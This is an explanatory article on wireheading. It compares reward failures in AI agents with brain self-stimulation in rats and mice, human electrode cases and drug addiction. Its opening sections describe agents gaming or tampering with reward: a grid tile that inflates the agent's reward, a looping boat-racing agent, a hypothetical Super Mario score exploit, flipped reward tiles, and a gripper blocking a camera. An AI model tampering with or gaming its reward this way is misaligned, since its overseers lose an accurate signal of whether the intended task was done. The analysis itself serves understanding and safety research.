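# Wireheading and drug addiction as models for reward failures in artificial agents

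## What wireheading means and how reward learning works

Wireheading means getting reward by acting on one's own reward signal, or on the channel that delivers it, instead of bringing about the outcomes the signal stands for. A reward signal is the quantity that a learning system works to increase or learns from. In an animal, it is a pattern of brain activity that food, water and sex normally produce, and in a program it is a number. The idea comes from experiments on laboratory animals, and AI researchers took it up because many of their machines also learn from reward. Drug addiction is relevant because addictive drugs act on the circuits that the early experimenters reached with wires, and writers on AI have often reasoned from rats and addicts to future machines. Whether that reasoning holds depends a good deal on how reward gets into a brain or a program.

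In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University introduced an experiment in which a rat with an electrode in its brain could press a lever to send a short burst of current through the electrode. The rat kept coming back to press the lever again. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, includes a similar case in a small simulated world. An agent moves about a grid of tiles and collects reward according to the grid's rules. One tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the programming language can safely hold, about 10^16. Ordinary collecting never comes near that figure, so stepping on the tile is the rational choice for an agent that simply maximises reward.

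In both cases an action yields reward without the thing that used to come with it. The rat gets no food from the lever, and the program's designer gets nothing useful from the tile. A person built the shortcut each time, so neither case shows that an animal or a machine would look for one where nobody had provided it.

The word comes from science fiction, though its first appearance is a little uncertain. Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers" appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later took the title "Death by Ecstasy", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Organlegging* entry. AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page reprints the opening, in which police in 2123 find a man dead in his armchair, with a cord running from a cylinder in the top of his head to a wall socket. Niven calls such a person a "current addict". A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed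 the story without seeing "wirehead", but found it in Niven's 1973 story "The Defenseless Dead". Another contributor credited William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but nobody in the thread produced the passage. This thin evidence suggests that the idea appeared in Niven's fiction in 1969 and the word a few years later.

The word then passed into writing on AI. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, cite theoretical discussions going back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By 2016 the word was in the title of a mathematical paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Africa and Ting trace the term to the rat experiments, which is where the idea came from, but they leave out the novelist.

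### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time. An agent that considered only the next reward would never accept a small loss now for a large gain later. Most methods therefore have the agent estimate *value*, the total future reward it expects from a state or an action, with later reward counting for less.

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.82 now if γ = 0.98, but only about 0.001 if γ = 0.5. A low discount factor amounts to impatience, which is one reason the discount factor appears in work on addiction.

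An agent does not know these values at the outset. It has to learn them, and the standard way is temporal-difference learning, which *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) dates to work by Richard Sutton in 1988. The method corrects one guess by means of the next. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the agent need not wait for the end of an episode to find out how things went, because it can compare its estimate with the reward and the new estimate available one step later. The comparison gives the reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

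δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

Here R is the reward just obtained, V(next) is the value of the state in which the agent has arrived, and V(now) is the value it had assigned to the state it is leaving. The agent then adjusts the old estimate by a fraction of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a positive δ means things went better than predicted, so the value goes up, and a negative δ means they went worse, so it goes down. When δ is zero, the prediction was right and the value stays the same.

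Suppose a hungry rat finds a food pellet every time it goes to the end of an alley. The pellet is worth R = 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and no later reward follows, so the term γV(next) is zero. The rat starts with no expectation of reward, so V = 0.

| Visit | V before | δ | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
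| 20 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.995 |

Each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n visits V = 1 − 0.9^n. The value approaches 1 and the error approaches 0. The pellet on the fiftieth visit is as large as the pellet on the first, but it is almost no surprise, so the rat learns almost nothing from it. V levels off at the size of the reward that the rat actually receives, and more visits will not push it higher.

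When a cue predicts a reward, the prediction error moves from the reward to the cue as the agent learns. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) includes a simulation in which a cue comes on at step 4 of each trial and a reward of 1 arrives at step 14, with γ = 0.98 and the same learning rate of 0.1. On the first trial, the error is 0 at the cue and +1 at the reward. By trial 300, it is 0 at the reward and +0.8171 at the cue, which is 0.98^10, the discounted value of a reward ten steps away. If the simulation then withholds the reward, the error is still +0.8171 at the cue but −1 at step 14, when the reward was due. The prediction error therefore tracks new information about reward, which can arrive well before the reward itself.

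An agent that chooses by stored values of this kind is *model-free*. It repeats actions that led to reward in the past. A *model-based* agent chooses by predicting the consequences of its options. A model-free agent can come to prefer the wireheading tile in the grid only after stepping on it, perhaps by accident, but a model-based agent with an accurate model of how it works could in principle predict the reward and go directly to the tile.

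### Dopamine and the brain areas involved

Brains seem to compute something close to δ. The evidence comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that influences other neurons. Many of these neurons sit in the ventral tegmental area, a small group of cells near the midline on the floor of the midbrain. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) summarises the standard finding that these neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and hold roughly steady when it is as expected. When an expected reward fails to arrive, their firing drops or pauses. These responses match the signs of δ in the simulated trials above.

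Nerve fibres run forward from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, a region low in the front of the brain that helps turn reward into motivated behaviour. Food, sex and rewarding electrical stimulation all raise dopamine there. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) describes two closely related roles for dopamine, which are signalling surprise about reward and driving the gradual updating of value. Calling these areas the "pleasure centre", as people often do, confuses this error signal about reward with a feeling of pleasure.

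### Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

Reward hacking is the broadest of the three terms. It covers any case in which an agent scores well on the reward as written while missing its purpose. The Next Web (2021) describes a well-known case in which a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a loop collecting points and never completed the track. The article compares this with the rats and their electrodes, but the comparison is loose because the program didn't tamper with the scoring. The game counted points as its makers had programmed it to, and the program could collect them without finishing the race.

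Reward tampering, the machine-learning name for wireheading, means changing the reward function, its inputs or its record. The program would have been doing this if it had found a way to write a number straight into the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves in the game. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set its own score. The paper labels this example only partly real, since the bug exists but the agent is hypothetical.

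The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Designers can fix the looping boat by writing a better reward, but that doesn't help with an agent that sets its own score, because the agent replaces whatever they wrote. Africa and Ting argue that this problem calls for systems in which the agent cannot control the reward signal at all.

Researchers define wireheading differently. Africa and Ting treat it as a subset of reward hacking, while Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering to exclude mere "gaming" of a reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) is narrower still. It uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the reward function's source code, and has separate names for manipulating the function's inputs and for influencing the people who train it. Because animals have no source code, the broad sense is better for comparing them with artificial agents.

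Definitions of wireheading also differ on who must do the interfering. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* describes a counter in the agent's head that registers how satisfied it is, and calls the agent wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up. By that definition, an experimenter could wirehead a rat by switching on the current. A stricter definition requires the agent's own action, so the rat has to press the lever. The stricter definition is the relevant one for machines, because the worry is about what they will learn or choose to do.

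### Three places where interference can happen

Reward passes through several stages between an event in the world and a change in behaviour. An agent, an experimenter or a drug can interfere with what the sensor reads, how the system computes reward from those readings, or the learning signal.

Interference at the sensor feeds false information to the rest of the system, which remains intact. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They classify this as reward hacking, but under Everitt and colleagues' definitions it seems closer to tampering with the reward function's inputs, which shows that the boundary between the two is unclear. Artificial sweeteners have a similar effect in animals, because the tongue signals sugar when there is none and the reward system responds correctly to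 that false signal.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate interference with the reward computation using a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers intend each diamond there to earn +1 and each rock −1. But these two values are stored on tiles of the grid, and the agent can flip each between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. A standard reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the intended rule gives −1 and the altered rule gives 3. The sensor readings remain accurate throughout. When a system learns its reward function from human feedback, misleading the people who give the feedback also interferes with the computation, because it changes how the system will compute reward later.

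Interfering with the learning signal δ has a different effect from interfering with the reward R. Suppose an agent rewrites its reward so that R is 1,000 instead of 1. In the alley example, the first error is then 1,000 and the value climbs towards 1,000. By the fiftieth visit the error has fallen to about 6, the same proportion as before, because the agent can learn to predict even an enormous reward. A boost applied to δ after the subtraction, however, can raise the value above any reward the agent ever receives. Some models of addiction, including the one in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), represent the effect of a drug as this kind of boost.

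The electrode bypasses the senses, so it does not deceive a sensor. Everitt and colleagues class it as tampering with the reward function because it directly increases reward. This is fair if the cells that the current excites carry something like R. If the current drives dopamine neurons, and those neurons carry the prediction error, then it acts on δ. The right classification may well depend on where the wire ends, because the reward function is not a separate, identifiable part of the brain.

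A similar doubt applies to drugs. Everitt and colleagues group pleasure-giving drugs with the electrode, as things that increase reward directly, whereas the addiction models have drugs act on the prediction error. In both accounts, the drug bypasses the senses.

A program's action can affect the sensor, as when a gripper blocks a camera, or the computation, as when an agent flips a number on a tile. The tile in *AIXIjs* is nominally a change to the sensors, but it overwrites the reward reading, so it replaces R in the equation. The agent normally can't alter the learning signal directly, because the training code calculates δ after the action, from whatever reward has come in, and nothing in either grid lets the agent write to that calculation. An agent with write access to its own training code would be an exception.

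## Animals that stimulate their own brains

Olds and Milner were looking for the brain systems that control sleep, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds repeated the bursts only there, and he went home sure that he had found something real. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) recounts how the work then moved to a box that Milner built, in which the rat could switch on the current itself.

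Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, compared how much each rat responded with the current on and with it off. They needed this comparison because a rat in a small box will occasionally press a lever even without stimulation. Their best-known results came from the septal area, a region near the midline in the lower part of the forebrain. According to figures reproduced by SimpleStudy, rats with electrodes there spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding when the lever delivered current, and 6 to 21 per cent when it did not.

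### How fast the rats pressed, and where

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the method more fully. When a rat stepped on a pedal, it received up to half a second of weak alternating current through a pair of thin silver wires. To get more, it had to release the pedal and press again. Pressing never brought any other reward. Without current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. Olds counted a brain site as rewarding if the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. At punishing sites, rats pressed only two or three times in the whole experiment.

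In one early survey, he and his co-workers placed 76 electrodes roughly at random in the middle and front of the brain. Rats worked to stimulate themselves at 36 of these points and avoided stimulation at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on motivation. The rats' willingness to work for added brain activity was hard to explain under the leading theory of the time, which held that hunger or pain greatly increases activity in the nervous system and that reward is simply the decrease in that activity.

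The pressing rate varied enormously with the position of the wire.

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst and sexual behaviour. The table is not a reliable ranking of how good each site felt, or even of how badly the rats wanted the current, because the pressing rate probably depends in part on how many reward cells lie near the wire. At some sites, the rate climbed steadily as Olds raised the current, which he attributed to the current reaching wider rings of reward cells around the tip. In part of the septal area, the rate jumped to about 500 presses an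 hour at the threshold current and stayed there even at fifteen times that current, apparently because only a narrow band of cells mattered.

Rats in a small box might press a pedal repeatedly without seeking the current, so Olds also tested two groups in a maze. All the rats had gone 24 hours without food. One group found food at the end of the maze, and the other found a pedal that delivered the current. The pedal group learned the maze almost as fast as the food group and eventually ran it as fast. Their average time for the first run of each day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, then 30, then 12, even though they had received no current since the day before. They were evidently running for the current they expected at the end.

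In another experiment, Olds measured how much pain rats would accept to stimulate their brains. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever for three more. Olds increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats working for brain stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks before they refused than rats working for food after a day without it. He estimated that the drive for stimulation was in some cases at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

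### Satiation and bodily need

Olds wanted to know whether rats became satiated with brain stimulation, as they do with food. In sessions of an hour a day, rats usually pressed the pedal at the same rate for the whole hour and for as many months as he tested them. When he left the pedal available for 24 or 48 hours, the result depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, which pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, made only about 1,000 presses in a full 24 hours. The familiar picture of a rat that presses until it collapses therefore applies to rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, since those with electrodes further forward seemed to become satiated after a while.

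Hunger and testosterone also affected how rewarding the current was. Olds tested rats hungry and full on alternate days, and at some electrode sites they pressed more when hungry. One rat pressed about three times as much when hungry at 10 microamperes, but hunger made no difference at any other current tested. Another rat, which Olds had castrated, had its electrode in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain. It responded well to 15 microamperes when injections kept its testosterone high, but ignored even 55 microamperes when its testosterone was low. Across 16 rats, hunger tended to increase pressing at sites where testosterone reduced it, and vice versa.

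These results come from small numbers of animals, but they complicate the idea that the electrode separates reward from the needs it normally serves. The current bypassed the senses and provided no calories, but at some sites its rewarding effect still seems to have depended partly on whether the animal needed food or sex. The reward number in a program has no such dependence unless a programmer adds one.

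### Do rats starve themselves?

The best-known claim about these experiments is that rats will starve to death at the lever. A rat will starve if it can eat only during a short daily session and chooses brain stimulation instead day after day. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let food-deprived rats press a bar for food only in such a session, and offered them stimulation at the same time. *On the neural computation of utility*, a review of research on brain stimulation, draws on this experiment and a later one for its statement that rats will give up their only daily chance to eat when brief, intense bursts of stimulation to the lateral hypothalamus are continuously available.

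Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave a rat access to stimulation around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all. The experimenters ended the test, and they saw no sign in the daily record that the rat would have stopped by itself. The rat survived the 20 days, so it must have drunk and had very probably eaten. Since the average includes any time it spent eating, drinking and sleeping, it must have pressed considerably faster than 29 times a minute when it was at the lever.

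The difference in timetable probably explains most of the difference in outcome. Rats neglected food when it was available only briefly and stimulation competed for the same minutes. Time spent at the stimulation lever cut into their only meal of the day, and they couldn't make up the loss later. With access at all hours, a rat can press for a long stretch, stop to eat, and come back. Continuous access to stimulation did not by itself lead to neglect of food, at least in the one rat that Valenstein and Beer followed.

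Limited foresight and hunger may also have made the short session more harmful. The harm from a missed meal comes hours later, and an animal that discounts the future steeply will give it little weight against stimulation it can have now. Hunger can also make the stimulation more appealing, as Olds found at sites in the posterior hypothalamus, so a rat that skips one meal may be even keener to press the lever the next day. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly. If they are right, the rat starved as much because of the schedule and its limited foresight as because the reward was irresistible.

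### Choosing the cells with light

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip. The medial forebrain bundle, a common target for these experiments, is a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus and carries signals in both directions. The ventral tegmental area contains several kinds of neuron. *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)* (Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi, 2024) explains that current in either place releases several chemical messengers in several parts of the brain. Experimenters can therefore show that an animal works for the current, but have trouble telling which cells it is working to excite.

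Optogenetics avoids this problem by making chosen neurons fire with light. Researchers inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually channelrhodopsin. They arrange the genetics so that only one type of cell, such as those that produce dopamine, makes the protein. They then implant an optic fibre above those cells. Under blue light, channelrhodopsin lets charged particles into the cells, which makes the cells fire. Neighbouring cells lack the protein, so they do not respond to the light directly. A control group can have the same surgery and light, but with a virus that carries only a fluorescent marker. If the control animals don't work for the light, its warmth or brightness can't explain why the others do.

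The first report of animals working for light that excites dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area appeared in 2011, according to Song and colleagues, who list many confirmations since. Exciting dopamine neurons is therefore sufficient for self-stimulation, but rodents will also work to excite some neurons that release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, and to silence some neurons that inhibit others. Not all dopamine neurons support self-stimulation. In one experiment that the review describes, animals worked to excite dopamine neurons connected mainly to the core of the nucleus accumbens, but not a group connected to its outer shell.

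In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues used the method on a neighbouring dopamine area that is important for movement. Eight mice had channelrhodopsin in the dopamine neurons there, and four control mice had only the marker. None of the mice were short of food. Pressing one of two levers produced five seconds of light pulses. The mice with channelrhodopsin quickly learned to press it, but the controls did not. When the experimenters made the other lever trigger the light instead, the three mice they tested switched to it.

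Rossi and colleagues tested for satiation by giving the mice two one-hour sessions about five minutes apart. Pressing did not fall in the second hour, whereas an animal working for food slows down as it gets full. The mice in this study worked only for light, so the comparison with food relies on earlier experiments. The test was also much shorter than Olds's, which lasted two days, although the results are consistent.

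The mice limited how much stimulation they took and how hard they worked for it. When a stimulation required three or five presses instead of one, they pressed more and received about as many stimulations as before, which suggested to Rossi and colleagues that the mice were aiming for a certain rate. In another test, the number of presses required rose by five after every stimulation, and the mice soon pressed less. When pressing stopped producing light, they gave up almost at once, faster than animals usually give up on a lever that used to deliver food. When the light came every ten seconds as long as they left the lever alone, they learned to press less.

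The tests of how hard the mice would work for the light help show whether it boosts δ in a way that prediction cannot cancel. If such a boost had kept raising the lever's value, the mice should have been willing to work harder and harder for the light, but after at least ten days of training they were not. The absence of satiation doesn't settle the question, because it shows only that stimulation doesn't fill a need the way food does.

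### Mice that persist under punishment

One sign of addiction is continuing despite harm, so researchers have added punishment to these experiments. Pascoli and colleagues argued in 2015 that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to move a mouse towards addiction. In 2018 they attributed compulsion in this kind of animal model to partly random changes in the strength of connections between neurons. On that account, two mice with the same genes and training could behave differently under punishment.

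In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice for about two weeks to poke their noses into a hole, which triggered three seconds of light stimulation to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Over the next three days, in one hour-long session a day, every third stimulation also brought a half-second shock to the feet. Some mice kept poking despite the shocks, while others quickly cut back. The mice that persisted made up half of a first batch of 38, 6 of 20 in each of two later batches, and 12 of 24 in another, a range of 30 to 50 per cent.

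Resistant and sensitive mice worked about equally hard when each stimulation required more and more pokes, so the resistant ones did not seem to want the light more. They were also no slower to react to a hot plate, so a difference in pain sensitivity is unlikely. But during training, before any shock, the resistant mice had already poked more and collected more light. Yang and colleagues suggest that these mice had formed a stronger habit and so took less notice when the consequences changed.

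Their main proposal concerns the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps an animal turn towards important events and defend itself against threats. Neurons there responded less in resistant mice when the light and shock arrived together. The experimenters then changed those neurons' activity with a drug that acted only on cells carrying an engineered receptor. Reducing the activity raised the number of resistant mice from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20. Increasing it in the batch of 24 lowered the number from 12 to 7. Neither change affected how much the mice worked for light when there was no shock.

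The first of these results is the stronger. A fall from 12 to 7 in 24 mice could easily be chance on the counts alone (a standard test gives a probability of about 0.24), although the resistant mice did take clearly less light under punishment when the neurons were more active. The rise from 6 to 16 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it compares the same mice before and after three more days of shocks, and some may have become used to them.

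The label "resistant" is also relative, because Yang and colleagues used a clustering program that sorted the mice by how similar their behaviour was to that of others in the batch. They also used a single, fairly mild strength of shock, whereas Olds kept raising his until the rats stopped. A resistant mouse might give up at a higher setting, so the experiment can't show that it has lost the ability to respond to punishment. All the mice were male, and stimulating one pathway doesn't reproduce the withdrawal and bodily effects that come with drugs. The experiment does seem to show that animals with similar motivation for the same artificial reward can respond very differently when seeking it is punished.

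### What the animal feels

Olds put the word "pleasure" in quotation marks when he wrote about these brain systems, which was sensible because all of the experiments measure only what an animal does. A rat might cross an electrified grid because the current on the other side feels good, but it would also cross if the current produced only a powerful urge for more of it.

A brain stimulation can seem attractive in one test but not in another. *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018) compared nucleus accumbens neurons that carry D1 dopamine receptors with those that carry D2 receptors. In one task, mice touched a metal spout to get a second of light. In the other, they got light by going to one corner of a chamber and moving about in it. Mice with light-sensitive D1 neurons touched the spout more than 500 times in half an hour on average, and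 they also sought out the corner. Mice with light-sensitive D2 neurons touched the spout dozens or hundreds of times but showed no preference for the corner, and a few gradually came to avoid it.

Rossi and colleagues tried to test for pleasure more directly. They let four mice keep the light on for as long as they held the lever down, reasoning that mice that enjoyed the stimulation would learn to hold the lever longer. Over six days, the presses got shorter, while their number stayed about the same. Rossi and colleagues took this as evidence against immediate pleasure, but allowed that the pleasure might come later or that the mice might be seeking the sudden drop in dopamine when the light goes off. Another possible explanation is that long bursts of stimulation made it hard for the mice to keep a paw still on the lever, since these neurons are also involved in movement. The mice may have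 wanted the light without liking it, but the length of a lever press is weak evidence either way.

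## People with electrodes, and the difference between wanting and liking

Unlike mice, people with electrodes in their brains can describe what the stimulation feels like, including whether they enjoy it. The human evidence is a few case reports, mostly on psychiatric patients and people with chronic pain or Parkinson's disease, and some of it comes from plainly unethical experiments.

### Robert Heath's patients

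The psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into patients' brains at Tulane University in 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he first aimed to find where disorders such as schizophrenia arise in the brain and perhaps cure them by stimulation. By 1963 his group had given a 35-year-old man a lever and a button that sent current to electrodes in his brain. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath's report on two patients, concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

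Heath's best-known subject was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression, whom he called B-19. For limited periods, B-19 could stimulate several regions of his own brain by pressing buttons, and he soon concentrated on the septal area, where Olds and Milner had got their best-known results in rats. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's counts of 1,200 presses in one three-hour session, an average of one every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 on two other occasions. B-19 protested each time the staff took the device away. He said that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) adds euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

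As that title suggests, Heath was using these feelings to try to make a gay man heterosexual. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and Heath paid a woman $50 to have sex with him during the experiment. The man in the 1963 experiment may not have agreed. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) point out in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* that the experimenters called him "clearly nonnormal" and never said that he had consented or understood the purpose. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* reports that Heath also tested a drug on a prisoner for the CIA, which he denied for decades.

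These abuses also weaken the evidence. A man in custody has good reason to tell his psychiatrist what the psychiatrist hopes to hear, which for Heath was pleasure and an interest in women. Elliot Valenstein, whose own rat had pressed a lever for 20 days, accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. The button counts are probably more reliable than the reported feelings, because B-19 kept choosing the same region when he could have stimulated others. But the counts, like a rat's lever presses, are weak evidence of how much he enjoyed the current.

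### The woman with a thalamic electrode

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, not to experiment on her sexuality, but she found that it also produced erotic sensations. These grew stronger when she ran the current continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm.

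Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. At her worst, the woman stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and kept using the device despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back after a short break. During the last two years the report covers, she also had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

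She often tampered with the device to increase the current, which makes her perhaps the closest human parallel to an agent that raises its own reward signal. Portenoy and colleagues also found that she became weak and lost feeling on her left side during stimulation, and that her verbal abilities got worse. They concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation, though one patient can't show how common the problem is. Mind Hacks mentions a milder case from 2005, a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got by switching his stimulator on and off.

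### Separating wanting from liking

Pleasure is the obvious explanation for all this, and in the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how experiments with sugar changed their minds. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. An experimenter can run sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth and count these reactions. Because the rat does not have to seek the sugar, the test measures something close to enjoyment separately from motivation.

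Drugs that block dopamine did not make rats lick their lips less, although they should have if dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues then used a poison to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally to sugar in the mouth. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their facial reactions were not just fixed reflexes. Raising dopamine made rats pursue and eat more food, but it did not make their reactions to the taste more positive.

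*Wanting* here means a pull towards a reward and the cues that predict it, and a person may not be aware of this pull. *Liking* is the response to the reward itself. The sites that increase liking are small and respond to opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own versions of it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a site of about 0.8 cubic millimetres in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Injecting an opioid-like drug there made rats react more positively to sugar, while injecting it in the other half of the ventral pallidum made them react less positively. Researchers are still finding such sites, most recently in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026). In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge suggests that intense pleasures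 are rarer than intense desires partly because the circuits for liking are smaller and more fragile.

These tests have limits. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) distinguishes a liking reaction, which an experimenter can see, from a conscious feeling of pleasure, which may need further brain activity. The tests also rely on tastes, so they can't directly measure how much a rat likes cocaine or an electric current. Studies of people fill part of this gap. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

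### How drugs could raise wanting alone

Robinson and Berridge published their incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. It begins with the finding that repeated, spaced doses of a drug can make the dopamine system react more strongly to it. This effect, called sensitisation, is the reverse of tolerance, and some individuals are much more prone to it than others. It can last for months or years after the last dose. Since dopamine drives wanting and not liking, a sensitised person will want the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

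The extra wanting is specific to the drug because dopamine surges when the drug and its cues are present. It therefore tends to come in bursts, when the person meets a cue in a place where the drug is usually available. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette in the middle of a long flight, but their craving rises as the plane approaches landing.

Two experiments show how strong wanting can be without pleasure. In the first, cocaine users could press one button for a salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. In the second, experimenters used light to stimulate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after a shock or two. These rats kept coming back to touch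 it, and even climbed over a barrier to reach it, though nothing suggests they enjoyed the shocks.

The theory implies that B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode may have wanted the current more than they liked it. In BBC's *The science of addiction*, Berridge describes B-19 as very sexually aroused and driven to masturbate, which sounds as much like wanting something more as like being satisfied. But B-19 said that he felt pleasure, and a supporter of the theory would have to doubt his words to explain this away. The woman's case fits the theory better, because she pursued the current while it was making her ill and she was asking others to stop her. Even so, she found the sensations pleasurable, and her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that handles sensation from the body, some distance from the dopamine neurons. Nobody measured dopamine in either patient, so their cases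 are compatible with the theory but do not test it.

### Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease gives better evidence, because the treatment changes dopamine directly. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of them may develop strong new urges. In some, these urges become compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating. The 45 per cent is an upper figure for urges of any kind, so the rate of compulsive gambling must be lower.

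Some patients also take far more L-Dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, than their doctors prescribe, and visit several neurologists for extra prescriptions. Robinson and Berridge do not say how common this overuse is. The patients do not seem to like the medicine more than others do, and their craving can grow stronger just after a dose, when withdrawal is very unlikely to be the cause. In one brain-imaging study, when patients with these problems looked at pictures related to their addiction, L-Dopa released more dopamine in their nucleus accumbens than in other patients'. Another study found that the amount of dopamine released correlated with how much patients said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

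The urges are new and begin after patients start the medication, which is hard to explain unless dopamine helps cause them. But more than half of the patients on agonists don't develop these urges, so the drugs must be acting on some prior vulnerability, as the theory supposes.

### Repeated conversations with a friendly AI

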